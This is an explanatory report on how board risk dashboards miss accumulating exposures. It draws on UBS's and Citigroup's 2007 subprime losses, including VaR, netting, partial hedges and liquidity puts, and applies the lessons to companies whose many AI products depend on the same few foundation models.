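# What Management Dashboards Miss About Accumulating AI Risk

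## How risk reaches a board report

A board risk report, or dashboard, is the regular summary of limits, indicators and ratings that a company's directors use to judge how much risk the company runs. Directors of a large company cannot examine each loan, trade or piece of software, so for most risks the report is all they see. Can every line of such a report be accurate while the report fails to show a growing exposure that the lines have in common?

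In late 2007, supervisors from five countries questioned eleven of the largest banks and securities firms about their risk management. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) traced most of the losses to concentrated holdings of American subprime mortgage debt, meaning loans to borrowers with weak credit. Several firms discovered that their total exposure was larger than they had first recognised. The supervisors finished the review before the crisis was over and called it an interim assessment, but later inquiries produced much more evidence of the same kind.

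Companies that use AI now make dashboards for their AI systems, often with one line per system. The banks' experience is relevant here because many of those systems run on the same few underlying models.

### From a trading desk to a green light

Suppose a bank's mortgage desk holds $10 billion of bonds backed by American home loans. The desk first classifies them as securities with the top credit rating, and from then on the record doesn't show the borrowers or their incomes. Some real firms made a worse mistake at this step. They held super-senior tranches, the slices of a pool of mortgage debt that take losses last, which were too new to have much price history. The Senior Supervisors Group found that these firms used the history of top-rated corporate bonds instead, because rating agencies had given both the same grade. The tranches turned out to behave quite differently from the bonds.

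Next, a model turns the holding into an amount at risk. For the imaginary desk, it produces a one-day value at risk (VaR) of $60 million at 99%, a figure that does not show the $10 billion. The model estimates that the desk will lose no more than $60 million on 99 days out of 100.

The desk then buys a hedge by paying an insurer to cover any losses on $9.5 billion of the bonds. The gross exposure, the full size of the position, is still $10 billion. Subtracting the hedge, which is called netting, leaves a net exposure of $0.5 billion, and the VaR falls in proportion, to $3 million. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the world's financial regulators, recommends in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013) that firms assess gross exposures and, where appropriate, net ones too. In 2007, several firms relied only on net exposure. They assigned zero risk to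 a bond paired with insurance against its default, assuming that the two prices would keep moving together as they had in the past. UBS held very large positions that its risk reports showed as almost nothing.

Netting is sound only if the insurer can pay on the day when everybody claims, and the net figure leaves that condition out. International rules now address part of this problem. The Basel Committee, the group of supervisors that writes global standards for banks, requires a bank that reduces its exposure to a borrower in this way to record an equal exposure to whoever sold the protection. Under that rule, the $9.5 billion would reappear as an exposure to the insurer.

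Companies outside finance also net their risks, though they seldom use the word. Suppose a customer-service chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers a month, and the staff who check its output should catch 95% of them. The gross figure is 1,000 and the net figure is 50. If the staff are tired or trust the chatbot too much, they will miss more errors than assumed, and the net figure will be too low.

The bank then aggregates its exposures, which means combining them across units and products to get a figure for the whole organisation. The mortgage desk's VaR is $3 million, the currency desk's is $8 million and the share desk's is $9 million. Those sum to $20 million, but the bank reports about $12 million because its model treats the three desks' bad days as independent. The bank's treasury holds another $4 billion of mortgage bonds as a cash-like reserve, and a lending unit has promised $6 billion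 to outside funds that buy the same bonds. The report lists the treasury's bonds in its liquidity pages and the promise in its credit pages. Every entry is correct, but the report never gives the bank's gross exposure to American home loans, which is $20 billion.

That missing number is a concentration. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Risk Concentration* rule defines a concentration as a single exposure, or a group of similar exposures, large enough to threaten the bank, and requires banks to add up similar exposures wherever they book them. The similarity may not be obvious, since ten loans of $100 million to ten parts suppliers are a $1 billion exposure to one carmaker if all ten sell only to that carmaker. Standard capital rules do little to capture this. The Basel Committee acknowledges that its minimum requirements implicitly assume a bank with infinitely many tiny exposures, and so no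 concentration, and it has added separate limits on large exposures for that reason.

Finding concentrations is also hard. According to the Basel Committee's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), many banks entered the financial crisis unable to add up exposures and identify concentrations quickly across the whole group. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) rated 31 of the world's most important banks and found that only two fully complied. Its *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (January 2026) described producing a timely and complete report on an unexpected question as a significant hurdle for some banks. These banks have large budgets, close supervision and exposures measured in dollars, while a company trying to add up its dependence on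 AI has none of those advantages.

Managers then compare the measured risk with a limit. The board sets a risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk it will accept, such as trading losses of no more than $500 million in a year. Managers divide that into limits for each unit, and the mortgage desk receives a VaR limit of $10 million a day. The desk's VaR is $3 million, so it has used 30% of its limit. This comparison is only as reliable as VaR, the measure used for both figures. Some firms told the Senior Supervisors Group that they had gone back to notional limits, which cap the face value of a position and involve no model. A cap of $5 billion on mortgage bonds, hedged or not, would have stopped the imaginary desk at half its present size.

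Many boards receive key risk indicators (KRIs) as well as limits. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) describes a KRI as a metric that gives an early signal of rising exposure, whereas a performance indicator records what has already happened. For example, customers' unpaid bills last quarter are a performance indicator, while the financial results of the company's 25 largest customers could serve as a KRI. Managers could decide in advance to tighten credit if more than five of the 25 report losses. Evidence is still needed to show whether an indicator chosen this way warns in time.

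The last step is to assign a colour. If the bank marks anything below 80% of a limit as green, the mortgage desk is green at 30% and would still be green at 79%. The directors see one green square among perhaps forty. That square doesn't show the $10 billion of bonds, the reliance on an insurer whose health the report omits, or the two other units with the same bet.

Some compression is unavoidable, since directors should not have to read individual trade records. The Basel Committee expects more aggregation the higher a report goes, so it also wants more written interpretation at the top, and directors who know what their reports leave out. It permits a bank to omit information only if the omission would not change a decision. That test is reasonable, but if a bank applies it to exposures one at a time, each may seem too small to matter, including all the ones that will fail together. The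 Committee does tell banks to consider more than the size and number of what they omit, but banks have to make that judgment themselves.

People also discard information. The Senior Supervisors Group found that in some firms the management hierarchy acted as a filter, and important data reached senior managers late or distorted.

### What a 99% figure leaves out

VaR was the main risk measure at most of the firms the supervisors questioned, and any AI metric of the form "99% of outputs pass" has the same structure. The following example compares two portfolios over 1,000 equally likely days.

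| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest loss on the best 990 days | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss on each of the next nine days | $12 million | $12 million |
| Loss on the worst day | $12 million | $2,000 million |
| **99% VaR** | **$10 million** | **$10 million** |
| Average loss over the ten worst days | $12 million | $211 million |

Both have the same VaR, and the figure is correct for both, but one of them can lose $2 billion in a day. *Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche, 2001) points out that VaR gives the minimum loss in the worst 1% of cases, while anyone would naturally want to know the average loss in those cases. That average is the expected shortfall, shown in the bottom row of the table. In the Basel Committee's *The market risk framework in brief* (2019), it replaces VaR in the capital rules for banks' trading, partly because VaR measured extreme losses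 poorly.

Another defect of VaR is that the risk of a whole portfolio can exceed the sum of its lines, even when each line is correct. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the standard example of two independent bonds, each with a 3% chance of default. At the 95% level, each bond alone has a VaR of zero, since 3% is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one defaults is 1 − 0.97², or 5.9%, which is more than 5%. If each bond is worth $100, the VaR of the pair is therefore $100.

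If the bonds instead share a cause and always default together, the chance of any default is back to 3% and the VaR of the pair is zero again, although the loss in a default is now $200 rather than $100. A board that relied on this number would consider the concentrated portfolio the safer of the two. The example shows the direction of the effect, but its size when failures are only partly linked depends on how they are correlated.

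Expected shortfall fixes both defects in theory, but it can't make up for unrepresentative data. If a model's 1,000 days all come from calm years, they don't include the $2 billion day, so expected shortfall can't account for it. Losses should exceed a correct 99% VaR less than once a quarter on average, but in the third quarter of 2007 the firms in the supervisors' survey each reported between two and sixteen such losses. When the firms recalculated VaR with recent prices, most of their figures rose by 30% to 80%, and some by 200% or more.

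In a stress test, somebody specifies a bad scenario and works out the loss without estimating how likely the scenario is. For example, if mortgage bonds fall 20% and the insurer cannot pay, the imaginary desk loses $2 billion. The scenario should be "severe but plausible", in the words of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee. A stress test can therefore reveal a concentration that VaR misses, but only if someone thinks of the right scenario and someone senior listens. Before the crisis, staff at some firms struggled to get managers to pay attention to scenarios with large price moves.

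### One model beneath many products

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that many companies build products on. Training one costs so much that few organisations do it. The developer sells access to the model, directly or through a cloud company. A customer's software sends text or images to the model over the internet and receives an answer. Some developers publish the model itself for others to download and run.

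Most companies use these models through products they buy from vendors. A vendor of recruitment software writes instructions for a foundation model, connects it to a database of job applications, adds an interface, and sells the result under its own name. A vendor of contract-review software does the same, perhaps with the same model, and so does the firm that supplies the customer-service chatbot. The buyer's register shows three suppliers in three departments. If all three products use the same model, and its developer withdraws it, changes it, or has trained it in a way that makes it misread a certain kind of document, all three may go wrong in the same week. A register that lists only vendors doesn't show this shared exposure. To find it, the buyer has to trace each product past its vendor to the model, cloud and data it depends on, a practice that insurers and investors call look-through.

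Such an exposure can become large without anyone making a bad decision. A company might have a committee that reviews each proposed use of AI and refers to the board any use that could cost more than $5 million in a day of failure. Over two years, the committee might approve forty tools that could each cost at most $2 million, thirty of which run on the same model. A day of failure in that model could then cost $60 million, twelve times the board's threshold, even though the committee followed its rule every time. Accumulating risk is risk that grows in this way, as an organisation adds many individually acceptable exposures, none of which breaches a limit. The mortgage desk could have reached $10 billion in the same way, a few bonds at a time.

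In the cases that follow, an inquiry by the firm or by outsiders later compared the danger with what managers and directors had been reading. The report also covers some banks that saw the mortgage losses coming. Each AI metric is then tested with the two questions that those forty approvals suggest: would the figure change as dependence on one model builds up, and would it change before the loss?

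## UBS in 2007: large positions that risk reports showed as almost nothing

Between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008, UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, wrote down American debt securities by about $42.8 billion, cutting their recorded value and taking the difference as a loss. About half, $21.7 billion, came from bonds with the highest credit rating available. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised the bank, investigated, and its report, *Subprime Crisis* (2008), is the main public account. The report concludes that UBS did not know the extent or nature of its exposure to subprime mortgages until the beginning of August 2007, although its systems generated a large volume of risk information.

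The commission drew partly on UBS's own inquiry. According to The Economist's *Wealth Mismanagement* (2008), twenty of the bank's lawyers produced a 400-page report, and UBS published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008. The commission's and the bank's accounts agree on the causes, but they aren't independent. A bank in trouble would also rather admit to ignorance than to recklessness, so there is reason for some caution about how little its managers said they knew.

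### The safest slice of a CDO

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a pool of debts that a bank pays for by selling bonds in tranches. The super-senior tranche was the last to take losses. It had the same AAA rating as the tranche just below it, and it paid very little interest because investors considered it almost free of risk.

Many of UBS's CDOs held the middle, or mezzanine, tranches of other mortgage pools rather than mortgages themselves, which made the top tranche much more fragile than it looked. For example, a CDO might own 100 mezzanine bonds, each from a different pool of home loans. Each bond starts losing money when its pool's losses exceed 9% and is wiped out when they reach 12%. The super-senior tranche makes up the top 60% of the CDO, so it loses money only after the lower tranches have absorbed losses equal to 40% of the CDO.

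If one pool does very badly, one bond in 100 becomes worthless and the super-senior holder loses nothing. If all the pools lose 10%, every bond loses a third of its value, and the super-senior holder still loses nothing. At 11%, every bond loses two-thirds of its value and the super-senior tranche loses 44%. At 12%, the bonds and the tranche are worthless. The tranche is very safe against heavy losses in a few pools, but it can lose everything if losses rise slightly across all of them. UBS's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2007) records that the chief executive, Marcel Rohner, told analysts in October 2007 that the bank was applying loss rates of between about 7% and 13% to subprime mortgages, depending on the year of the loans. In this imaginary CDO, the super-senior tranche would lose nothing at the low end of that range and everything at the high end.

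UBS held about $50 billion of super-senior tranches just before the crisis, partly because its CDO desk in New York earned fees for creating CDOs and few outside investors wanted these low-paying top slices. The commission found that, towards the end of the boom, the business worked only as long as banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup were willing to keep the tranches themselves.

The tranches were also slightly profitable to hold. UBS could borrow cheaply because of its high credit rating, and it passed the money on to all its businesses at the same favourable rates, whatever they did with it. A desk could fund a super-senior tranche at those rates and keep the small difference in interest, which traders call a carry trade. The position had to be huge to be worth having. If the difference were 0.2 percentage points a year, $1 billion of bonds would earn only $2 million, while $50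 billion would earn $100 million. After reading the shareholder report, the financial journalist Felix Salmon pointed out in *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* that UBS had bought $20.8 billion of its $50 billion in tranches from other firms. He had first supposed that banks were simply stuck with tranches they couldn't sell.

None of this seemed to depart from the bank's conservative risk appetite. UBS had lost heavily on Swiss commercial mortgages in the 1990s, and afterwards it favoured securities it thought it could sell easily over loans it could not. Its senior managers turned down risks they could see, repeatedly refusing requests for higher risk limits and rejecting several leveraged finance deals, which involve lending to companies with heavy debts. According to The Economist, leveraged finance got plenty of attention in group-level meetings, while subprime exposure did not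 make it onto the agenda.

### How the rating removed the positions

UBS's risk controllers relied mainly on VaR and stress tests. As at other firms, a super-senior tranche's credit rating determined which price history went into its VaR. The bank's *Shareholder Report on UBS's Write-Downs* (2008) explained that the AAA rating led to a five-year series in which prices had barely moved. Even an unhedged tranche therefore added little to VaR. Staff regarded the positions as "VaR neutral", so the positions did not appear in key internal reports.

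A suspicious risk controller would have had trouble checking. The bank's data did not include the borrowers' credit scores, the year the loans were made, or whether a loan had first claim on the house. It did not separate CDOs from ordinary asset-backed securities. The CDO desk and the risk controllers generally did not examine the mortgages underlying a tranche. In the imaginary CDO above, the outcome depends on whether the underlying pools lose 10% or 12%, and UBS's systems held little of the information needed to estimate this.

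The whole investment bank's ten-day VaR, at 99% confidence, rose from 454 million Swiss francs at the end of June 2007 to 676 million at the end of September. The finance chief, Marco Suter, attributed the increase mainly to more volatile markets, so VaR rose after prices had moved. UBS's super-senior holdings had been growing throughout the first half of the year. Because the VaR figure covers only ten days, it would be unfair to compare 454 million francs directly with a year's write-downs of $21.7 billion. But UBS (2008) later acknowledged in its second-quarter accounts that its VaR had not accurately captured the risks of certain positions, particularly credit exposures.

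The low VaR also kept regulatory capital requirements from limiting these positions. Regulators based the capital a bank needed for its trading positions largely on its VaR, and Rohner told analysts that these positions had historically attracted almost no capital charge. UBS could therefore add another billion dollars of super-senior tranches with little increase in its measured risk or required capital.

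### A 3% hedge that counted as 100%

UBS hedged some of its super-senior tranches by paying an insurer to cover their full value. For others, it bought protection against only the first few per cent of loss, usually 2% to 4%, in what the bank called AMPS trades (for "Amplified Mortgage Portfolio"). The desk had studied past price movements and concluded that this much cover would protect UBS from any loss, so it treated the tranches as fully hedged. UBS tended to choose the partial hedge, which was cheaper, over full insurance.

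UBS then netted off the hedged positions. Senior managers saw only net figures for subprime exposure, which left out any position with 2–4% cover. The table below shows a hypothetical $10 billion super-senior holding with cover for the first 3% of losses, or $300 million.

| Fall in value | Loss before the hedge | Hedge pays | Bank loses | Exposure in the net report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 million | $200 million | $0 | $0 |
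| 3% | $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
| 5% | $500 million | $300 million | $200 million | $0 |
| 20% | $2,000 million | $300 million | $1,700 million | $0 |
| 40% | $4,000 million | $300 million | $3,700 million | $0 |

Subtracting the protection from the position would have given a net exposure of $9.7 billion. The bank could reach zero only by assuming that prices would never fall by more than 3%, a forecast that looked like a measurement in the net report. According to the shareholder report, which Salmon quotes, tranches with this partial cover had produced about 63% of all UBS's super-senior losses by the end of 2007, and much of the protection was exhausted.

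The rating and the netting each lowered the reported risk independently, so correcting one would not have been enough. UBS had not yet directly hedged some of its super-senior tranches, so netting should not have removed them from the reports, but their rating kept their VaR close to zero. The treatment of hedges also misled the desk's managers about their own business. Before creating a CDO, UBS held the mortgage securities unhedged in a "warehouse". Once the desk had turned them into a CDO, kept the top tranche and bought a hedge, its managers believed that the bank's risk had fallen. They saw each new CDO as an improvement, even as the bank's super-senior holdings grew.

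UBS had many reports meant to show its property risks across the portfolio. None gave the investment bank's gross subprime exposure, partly because positions were netted and partly because the data were incomplete. The chairman and chief executive received their first comprehensive view on 6 August 2007. That month, UBS held 173.8 billion francs of positions in the American mortgage market that would lose money if the market fell, and 66.1 billion that would gain.

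### Approvals without a ceiling

Staff at UBS reviewed these trades one at a time. Each CDO and each AMPS hedge went through approval at a fairly late stage, which the commission judged a considerable weakness. By the time anyone asked for approval of a hedge, the bank already owned the tranche, so refusing would only have left the position unprotected. Like the imaginary committee that approved forty AI tools, the reviewers were never required to consider the total.

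UBS had a procedure for approving a new line of business as a whole. The commission thought the volume of AMPS trades called for this procedure, which might have led to a cap on the trades' face value. Staff were preparing an application in mid-2007 but dropped it when the market collapsed. Most of the business lines involved had no cap on face value. The warehouse also had no overall limit on its size during 2006 and 2007, according to the shareholder report quoted in Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008).

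From 2005, some managers worried about how fast the bank's balance sheet, the total of everything it owned, was growing, and they discussed limiting it. In March 2007 a group risk committee rejected hard limits for the time being, and UBS introduced them only in the middle of that year. The bank had never treated its balance sheet as a way to manage risk appetite because it trusted its other controls to do that. At the end of May 2007, the fixed-income managers wrote in a paper that they expected the securitisation business to expand considerably and to need substantially higher VaR limits.

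When UBS first published the face value of its super-senior holdings, in October 2007, Rohner said the bank had been very reluctant to do so because the amount "can be very misleading". The total combined tranches with different collateral, different amounts of protection beneath them and different rights in a default. At the time, UBS valued even its mezzanine holdings at anywhere between 70% and 100% of face value. These differences are a good reason not to treat face value as an estimate of loss, but a weaker reason not to cap it, because a cap only has to stop a position growing while people find out what is in it.

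A cap can also be too high, or can apply to assets that people have misunderstood. UBS's liquidity managers, who invested the group's spare cash, held about $30 billion of asset-backed securities in June 2007. Their portfolio always had limits on face value, including limits by sector and issuer. They expected to be able to sell the securities within a month at an acceptable price, but they couldn't. UBS wrote down $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserves.

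### Stress tests drawn from good years

Stress testing, the main risk tool of UBS's top executives, should have caught what VaR missed, but the scenarios were much too mild. Staff running simulations discarded harsher assumptions as unrealistic, and the commission found that the bank's governing bodies had not challenged the scenarios enough. Before the crisis, all but one of the property reports projected modest losses. The other projected a larger loss, though still a small fraction of what UBS eventually wrote down, and few people outside the risk department received it.

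The stress tests were also less independent of VaR than they looked. Risk.net's *UBS report lists failures in risk management* noted that both relied on the same five years of "relatively positive growth". The desk had sized its AMPS hedges from past price movements too. The VaR, stress tests and hedges all extrapolated from calm markets, so a nationwide fall in house prices would prove them all wrong at once. A director who saw a low VaR, a small stress loss and a full hedge might still have taken some comfort, because they looked like three separate checks that agreed. The commission described a chain reaction in which people misjudged the AAA securities at the start and nobody at any later stage corrected the error.

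The CDO desk was also convinced it could sell its super-senior tranches at short notice, or buy more hedges, if it needed to. By the end of October 2007, Rohner was telling analysts there was "essentially no market" for the tranches.

### Insurance that failed with the asset

UBS had insured the remaining tranches in full, mostly with monoline insurers, whose only business is guaranteeing bonds. Because these hedges covered the entire loss, netting them off was more defensible than netting off a 3% hedge, provided the insurers could pay.

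The monoline insurers' ability to pay depended on the same mortgages. A monoline that has guaranteed many CDOs owes its customers more as the CDOs lose value, and it becomes more likely to fail just as those customers need its money. Bankers call this wrong-way risk. UBS judged the insurers mainly by its own internal ratings, and did not account for wrong-way risk or for how much it was relying on the same few companies. When an analyst asked about the bank's exposure to monolines on the October 2007 call, Suter replied that UBS did not consider it "to be of any significance".

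UBS reported that at the end of June 2008 it had protection from monoline insurers on CDOs of American mortgage securities with a face value of $11.5 billion. The CDOs were by then worth $3.9 billion, so on paper the insurers owed UBS the difference, $7.6 billion. UBS had already written off $4.6 billion of that because it doubted that they would pay. It considered $2.3 billion of the protection completely ineffective, so it added the CDOs behind that protection back to its reported super-senior exposure, which had excluded them because they were hedged.

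Between the end of March and the end of June 2008, the amount the monolines owed on all their contracts protecting specific UBS positions rose from $8.9 billion to $9.5 billion, while the value UBS placed on those claims fell from $6.3 billion to $4.0 billion.

### What the bank's own analysts warned about

A research group in UBS's investment bank, separate from the trading desks, studied the subprime market closely and wrote about it in three periodicals, *Mortgage Strategist*, *CDO Insight* and *CDO Performance Reports*. The group also gave investors a telephone presentation called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?". From the beginning of 2007, one of its central questions was whether models could value subprime securities properly, or whether the right price was the one in the ABX, a set of market indices that tracked subprime bonds. A reader of this research could have concluded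 that the market was getting worse, but the CDO and mortgage desks still asked for higher limits that year.

UBS's analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer and gave no warning about them, and the commission stopped short of concluding that the bank had the answer in-house and ignored it. A manager who had read every issue and believed it all might have sold the lower tranches and kept the super-senior ones, which produced the largest loss. The question about models and market prices came closer to the problem, since the bank was valuing its super-senior tranches with a model.

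UBS had a better opportunity when Dillon Read Capital Management, a hedge fund it had set up in 2005, lost money on subprime securities and closed in 2007. When a group risk committee discussed the losses, the internal auditors pointed out that an AAA rating on a CDO did not mean the same thing as an AAA rating on other bonds. Neither investigation found evidence that anyone followed this up. The committee did rightly ask whether the investment bank was running risks similar to the fund's, and it ordered a thorough analysis that staff called a "Deep Dive", but the results arrived after the crisis had begun.

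Other concerns also had no effect. Senior executives brought up the American housing market in September 2006, and the investment bankers assured them that all was well. The internal auditors repeatedly criticised the investment bank's computer systems and approval processes, but none of their audits warned about subprime securities.

### How the commission judged the bank

The commission found no evidence that managers had deliberately harmed UBS or knowingly taken incalculable risks for their bonuses. It also did not find that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. The managers responsible kept adding super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007, which the commission took as a sign that they believed the bank was safe. The commission added that almost all other market participants had made the same errors and that supervisors had not seen the danger in time.

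That last argument deserves less weight because the commission was itself one of those supervisors. It is probably right that nobody could have foreseen exactly how the crisis would unfold, or how fast, but UBS could have added up its holdings without predicting the crisis. The commission also notes in its own report that some competitors had started to cut their exposure to American housing in the third quarter of 2006, and supervisors who compared firms found real differences in how early they had reacted.

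The commission nevertheless held the bank responsible for neither correctly assessing nor adequately limiting the risks of its super-senior tranches and other asset-backed securities. It called this a grave omission and ruled that it violated the requirement of proper business conduct in Swiss banking law. The commission took no action against any individual and judged none of the bank's current leaders unfit.

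The commission thought the combination of failures had done the damage, and the ruling does not establish which mattered most. UBS did not try to weigh the causes against each other. The commission accepted the lack of balance-sheet limits as a legitimate business decision. UBS was more critical of itself in a later report, summarised in WealthBriefing's *UBS Cites Cultural Failings, Complacent Management In Probing New Report*, which listed the lack of those limits and of any overall assessment of its risk positions among the causes of its losses.

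## Citigroup in 2007: exposures spread across units and off the balance sheet

On 15 October 2007, Citigroup, the largest bank in the United States, told investors that its investment bank had just under $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages. On 4 November it put the figure at about $55 billion. The first figure had left out super-senior CDO tranches, the slices that caused UBS's largest loss, and promises to buy short-term debt backed by such tranches. In the fourth quarter, Citigroup wrote those positions down by $14.3 billion.

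Nobody at the top of UBS had a gross figure until August 2007. By April of that year, Citigroup's staff had recorded most of the missing amount in documents that went to senior managers, but they left it out of the total because they thought it was safe.

Most of the public evidence comes from two American bodies. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress set up, questioned Citigroup's executives under oath in April 2010, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued the bank that July. The executives were defending their own conduct, and the allegations in the SEC's *Complaint* (2010) never went to trial because Citigroup settled.

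### A promise to buy

A CDO can raise money by selling commercial paper, which is debt that matures in days or weeks, instead of only long-term bonds. Commercial paper was cheaper, but the CDO's mortgage bonds last for years, so the CDO must sell new paper each time the old paper matures. If nobody buys the new paper, the CDO cannot repay the previous holders.

Citigroup's commercial bank, Citibank, dealt with this problem by selling a liquidity put. In return for an annual fee, it promised to buy the paper if the CDO ran out of buyers or if the interest they demanded rose past an agreed level. The CDO's super-senior tranche backed the paper, so owning the paper was economically the same as owning the tranche.

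Suppose a CDO funds a $1 billion super-senior tranche with 30-day paper. As long as investors buy new paper every month, Citibank collects its fee without lending anything. If they refuse one month, Citibank has to pay out $1 billion and then owns what amounts to a super-senior tranche. Until then its exposure was only contingent, meaning it would become real if some event occurred, and the $1 billion was not on its balance sheet.

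According to *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the Commission's final report, the trading desk saw the fee as "practically free money" because it believed that nobody would ever use the puts. At first Citibank could use its own models to decide how much capital to hold against them, and those models showed only a remote chance of having to pay. Regulators later required it to hold a small amount. If the fee on the imaginary put were $1.5 million a year and the required capital were $3 million, the bank would earn 50% a year on that capital.

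The investment bank had a larger incentive. Nestor Dominguez, who co-headed the CDO desk, testified that it earned a one-time fee of 0.5% to 2% of the assets in each CDO, or $5 million to $20 million on a $1 billion deal. Citibank carried the risk of the puts, while the desk's traders received bonuses for creating deals, regardless of how they later performed. An unsigned internal document pointed out that this gave the desk a reason to underprice the puts, since cheap puts made CDOs easier to sell.

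### Approval without a market freeze

A liquidity put can hurt a bank even if no homeowner defaults, because investors may stop buying the paper out of worry alone. Citigroup's committee for approving new financial products considered the credit risk of the underlying securities but not a general disruption of the market, and it judged the puts to be low-risk. The bank's federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), knew about the puts. But the order it was enforcing, which dated from Citigroup's dealings with Enron, the failed energy company, only required it to check whether Citibank had a process for reviewing the product.

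This omission mattered more as the number of puts grew. In written answers to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), Citigroup listed 17 CDOs with paper of this kind, the earliest from July 2003 and the latest from March 2006. Suppose each put had a 1% chance of being used in any year. If the 17 were independent, Citibank would have about a 16% chance of having to honour at least one and practically no chance of having to honour them all. If they could only be triggered together, for example by investors refusing anything connected with mortgages, it would have a 1% chance of having to honour all 17 at once. A committee examining one put at a time would find the same 1% risk in either case.

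In October 2006, Citigroup's own financial control group warned in a memo that a cut in the bank's credit rating could bring $26 billion of puts onto the balance sheet simultaneously, and called this a "severe concentration risk". The money would fall due just when Citigroup looked weak. Dominguez told the Commission that the memo led to a lot of discussion, and that the bank decided it had priced the puts appropriately because comparable products were even cheaper. That comparison could show only that Citigroup charged at least as much as its competitors, not where it would find $26 billion, and those competitors might have overlooked the same risk.

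Citibank's treasury capped the total amount of liquidity puts, a kind of limit that UBS mostly lacked, and the desk stopped writing them in early 2006 after one last exception. The exposure still grew in another form. By the middle of that year, the investment bank was keeping the super-senior tranches of most of the subprime CDOs it created. In November 2007 it directly held tranches from 30 CDOs, 26 of which had closed after the last CDO with a put. The risk department also had a broader limit that covered top-rated securities, including the puts, but the Commission's chairman, Phil Angelides, said that the CDO desk was raising its limits from about $30 billion to $35 billion in 2007.

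In the summer of 2007, demand for commercial paper collapsed because investors could not tell which issuers held subprime debt. In August, Citigroup began buying the paper issued by the CDOs before they could force it to, and by mid-September it owned about $25 billion, nearly all of it. Murray Barnes, a risk manager who covered the CDO desk, testified that even in October the bank's model projected that all the CDOs behind the puts would eventually repay in full. By the bank's estimate, the committee had been right about credit risk, but Citibank still had to find $25 billion in a few weeks.

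Companies can also acquire contingent exposures to AI models. If ten products run on different models but would all switch to the same backup, a register of the models in daily use will not show how much depends on the backup.

### One CDO, several claims

A large bank can deal with the same CDO in several ways. The table shows claims that the units of an imaginary bank might have on a single $1 billion CDO.

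| Unit | Claim | Amount | Where the bank records it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage desk | Loan to a lender whose mortgages are in the pool | $50 million | Secured lending |
| CDO desk | Lower tranches it has not sold | $40 million | Trading stock |
| Derivatives desk | Insurance it has sold on a middle tranche | $60 million | Derivatives |
| Commercial bank | Liquidity put on the super-senior tranche | $700 million | Off-balance-sheet commitments |

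The bank has $850 million that depends largely on the same home loans. A manager who asks each unit for its subprime holdings may hear only about the first two lines, totaling $90 million, because the others look like a derivative and a funding promise.

Citigroup's real structure was more complicated. One unit of the investment bank handled mortgage securities, and another handled CDOs. Desks in New York and London created CDOs and kept super-senior tranches. Citibank wrote the puts. Dominguez added that a Citigroup CDO might well own pieces of earlier Citigroup CDOs. The consumer lending division, outside the investment bank, had its own subprime mortgages. Even the $55 billion announced in November covered only the investment bank, not the whole group.

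The units did not share their opinions of the market either. Susan Mills, who ran mortgage finance, reduced her group's purchases while the CDO desk was seeking higher limits. When Angelides asked her whether the two groups had communicated, she answered "No". According to supervisors' notes from a November 2007 meeting, the chief risk officer, David Bushnell, said that the firm lacked an adequate consolidated understanding of its risks.

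Bushnell had plenty of staff and access. He oversaw about 2,700 people and met the chief executive, Charles Prince, alone every week. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Interview of Charles O. Prince* (2010), one of Prince's first acts on taking over in 2003 was to make the chief risk officer report directly to him, independently of the business units.

### How reported exposure fell

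In July 2007, Citigroup told investors that it had cut its subprime exposure from $24 billion to $13 billion in six months. The SEC alleged that part of this fall came from repackaging. As a hypothetical example, suppose the bank holds $1 billion of subprime bonds and counts them as subprime exposure. It turns them into a CDO, sells the lower tranches for $300 million and keeps the $700 million super-senior tranche, which it doesn't count. Its reported exposure falls by $1 billion, but its real exposure falls by only $300 million.

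On 27 July, Citigroup told bond investors that it had reduced its subprime exposure by roughly 45%. In November, it still held super-senior tranches from two CDOs, Bonifacius, which closed on the day of that statement, and Jupiter, which closed six days later. A director using the 45% figure as a risk indicator would have concluded that the bank was getting out of subprime.

According to the internal documents, the tranches and puts were left out because the investment bank considered their risk of default "extremely small". Barnes described two stress tests that would also have shown a loss of zero on the super-senior tranches until September 2007. One replayed three-month market movements since the late 1990s, and the other assumed the worst movement in every market happened at once. Even the second test could not show a loss on holdings that had no recorded losses. Risk managers also made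 their own estimate of an extreme loss, with a probability of three in 10,000, but Barnes conceded that they had relied too heavily on the same history.

Barnes also admitted that the bank had not examined the loans underlying the tranches. Prince wrote that he did not believe Citigroup had used its own models before 2007 to judge the mortgage securities inside CDOs. He also wrote that relying on ratings was standard in the industry.

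The positions also looked small next to the size of the bank. Bushnell pointed out that $43 billion was less than 2% of a $2.3 trillion balance sheet. But the excluded positions were about twice Citigroup's 2006 income, which was about $20.6 billion by the regional figures it gave the Commission. Income in a good year was a more useful comparison for a board deciding whether it could ignore the positions.

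### What directors and investors heard

The board's audit and risk committee received much fuller information than investors did. The table shows separately what each received, along with the information managers had before either of them.

| Date in 2007 | Inside Citigroup | Told to investors |
|---|---|---|
| April | Managers: $37.8 billion of super-senior tranches and puts, listed but excluded from the CDO unit's subprime exposure | No figure |
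| 10 July | Managers: about $39 billion, again excluded | |
| 20 July | | $13 billion |
| 1 October | | Slightly less than $13 billion |
| 4 October | Managers: $55.7 billion in total | |
| 15 October | Board committee: $13 billion, with a further $16 billion of super-senior debt and $27 billion of puts | Slightly less than $13 billion |
| 4 November | | About $55 billion |

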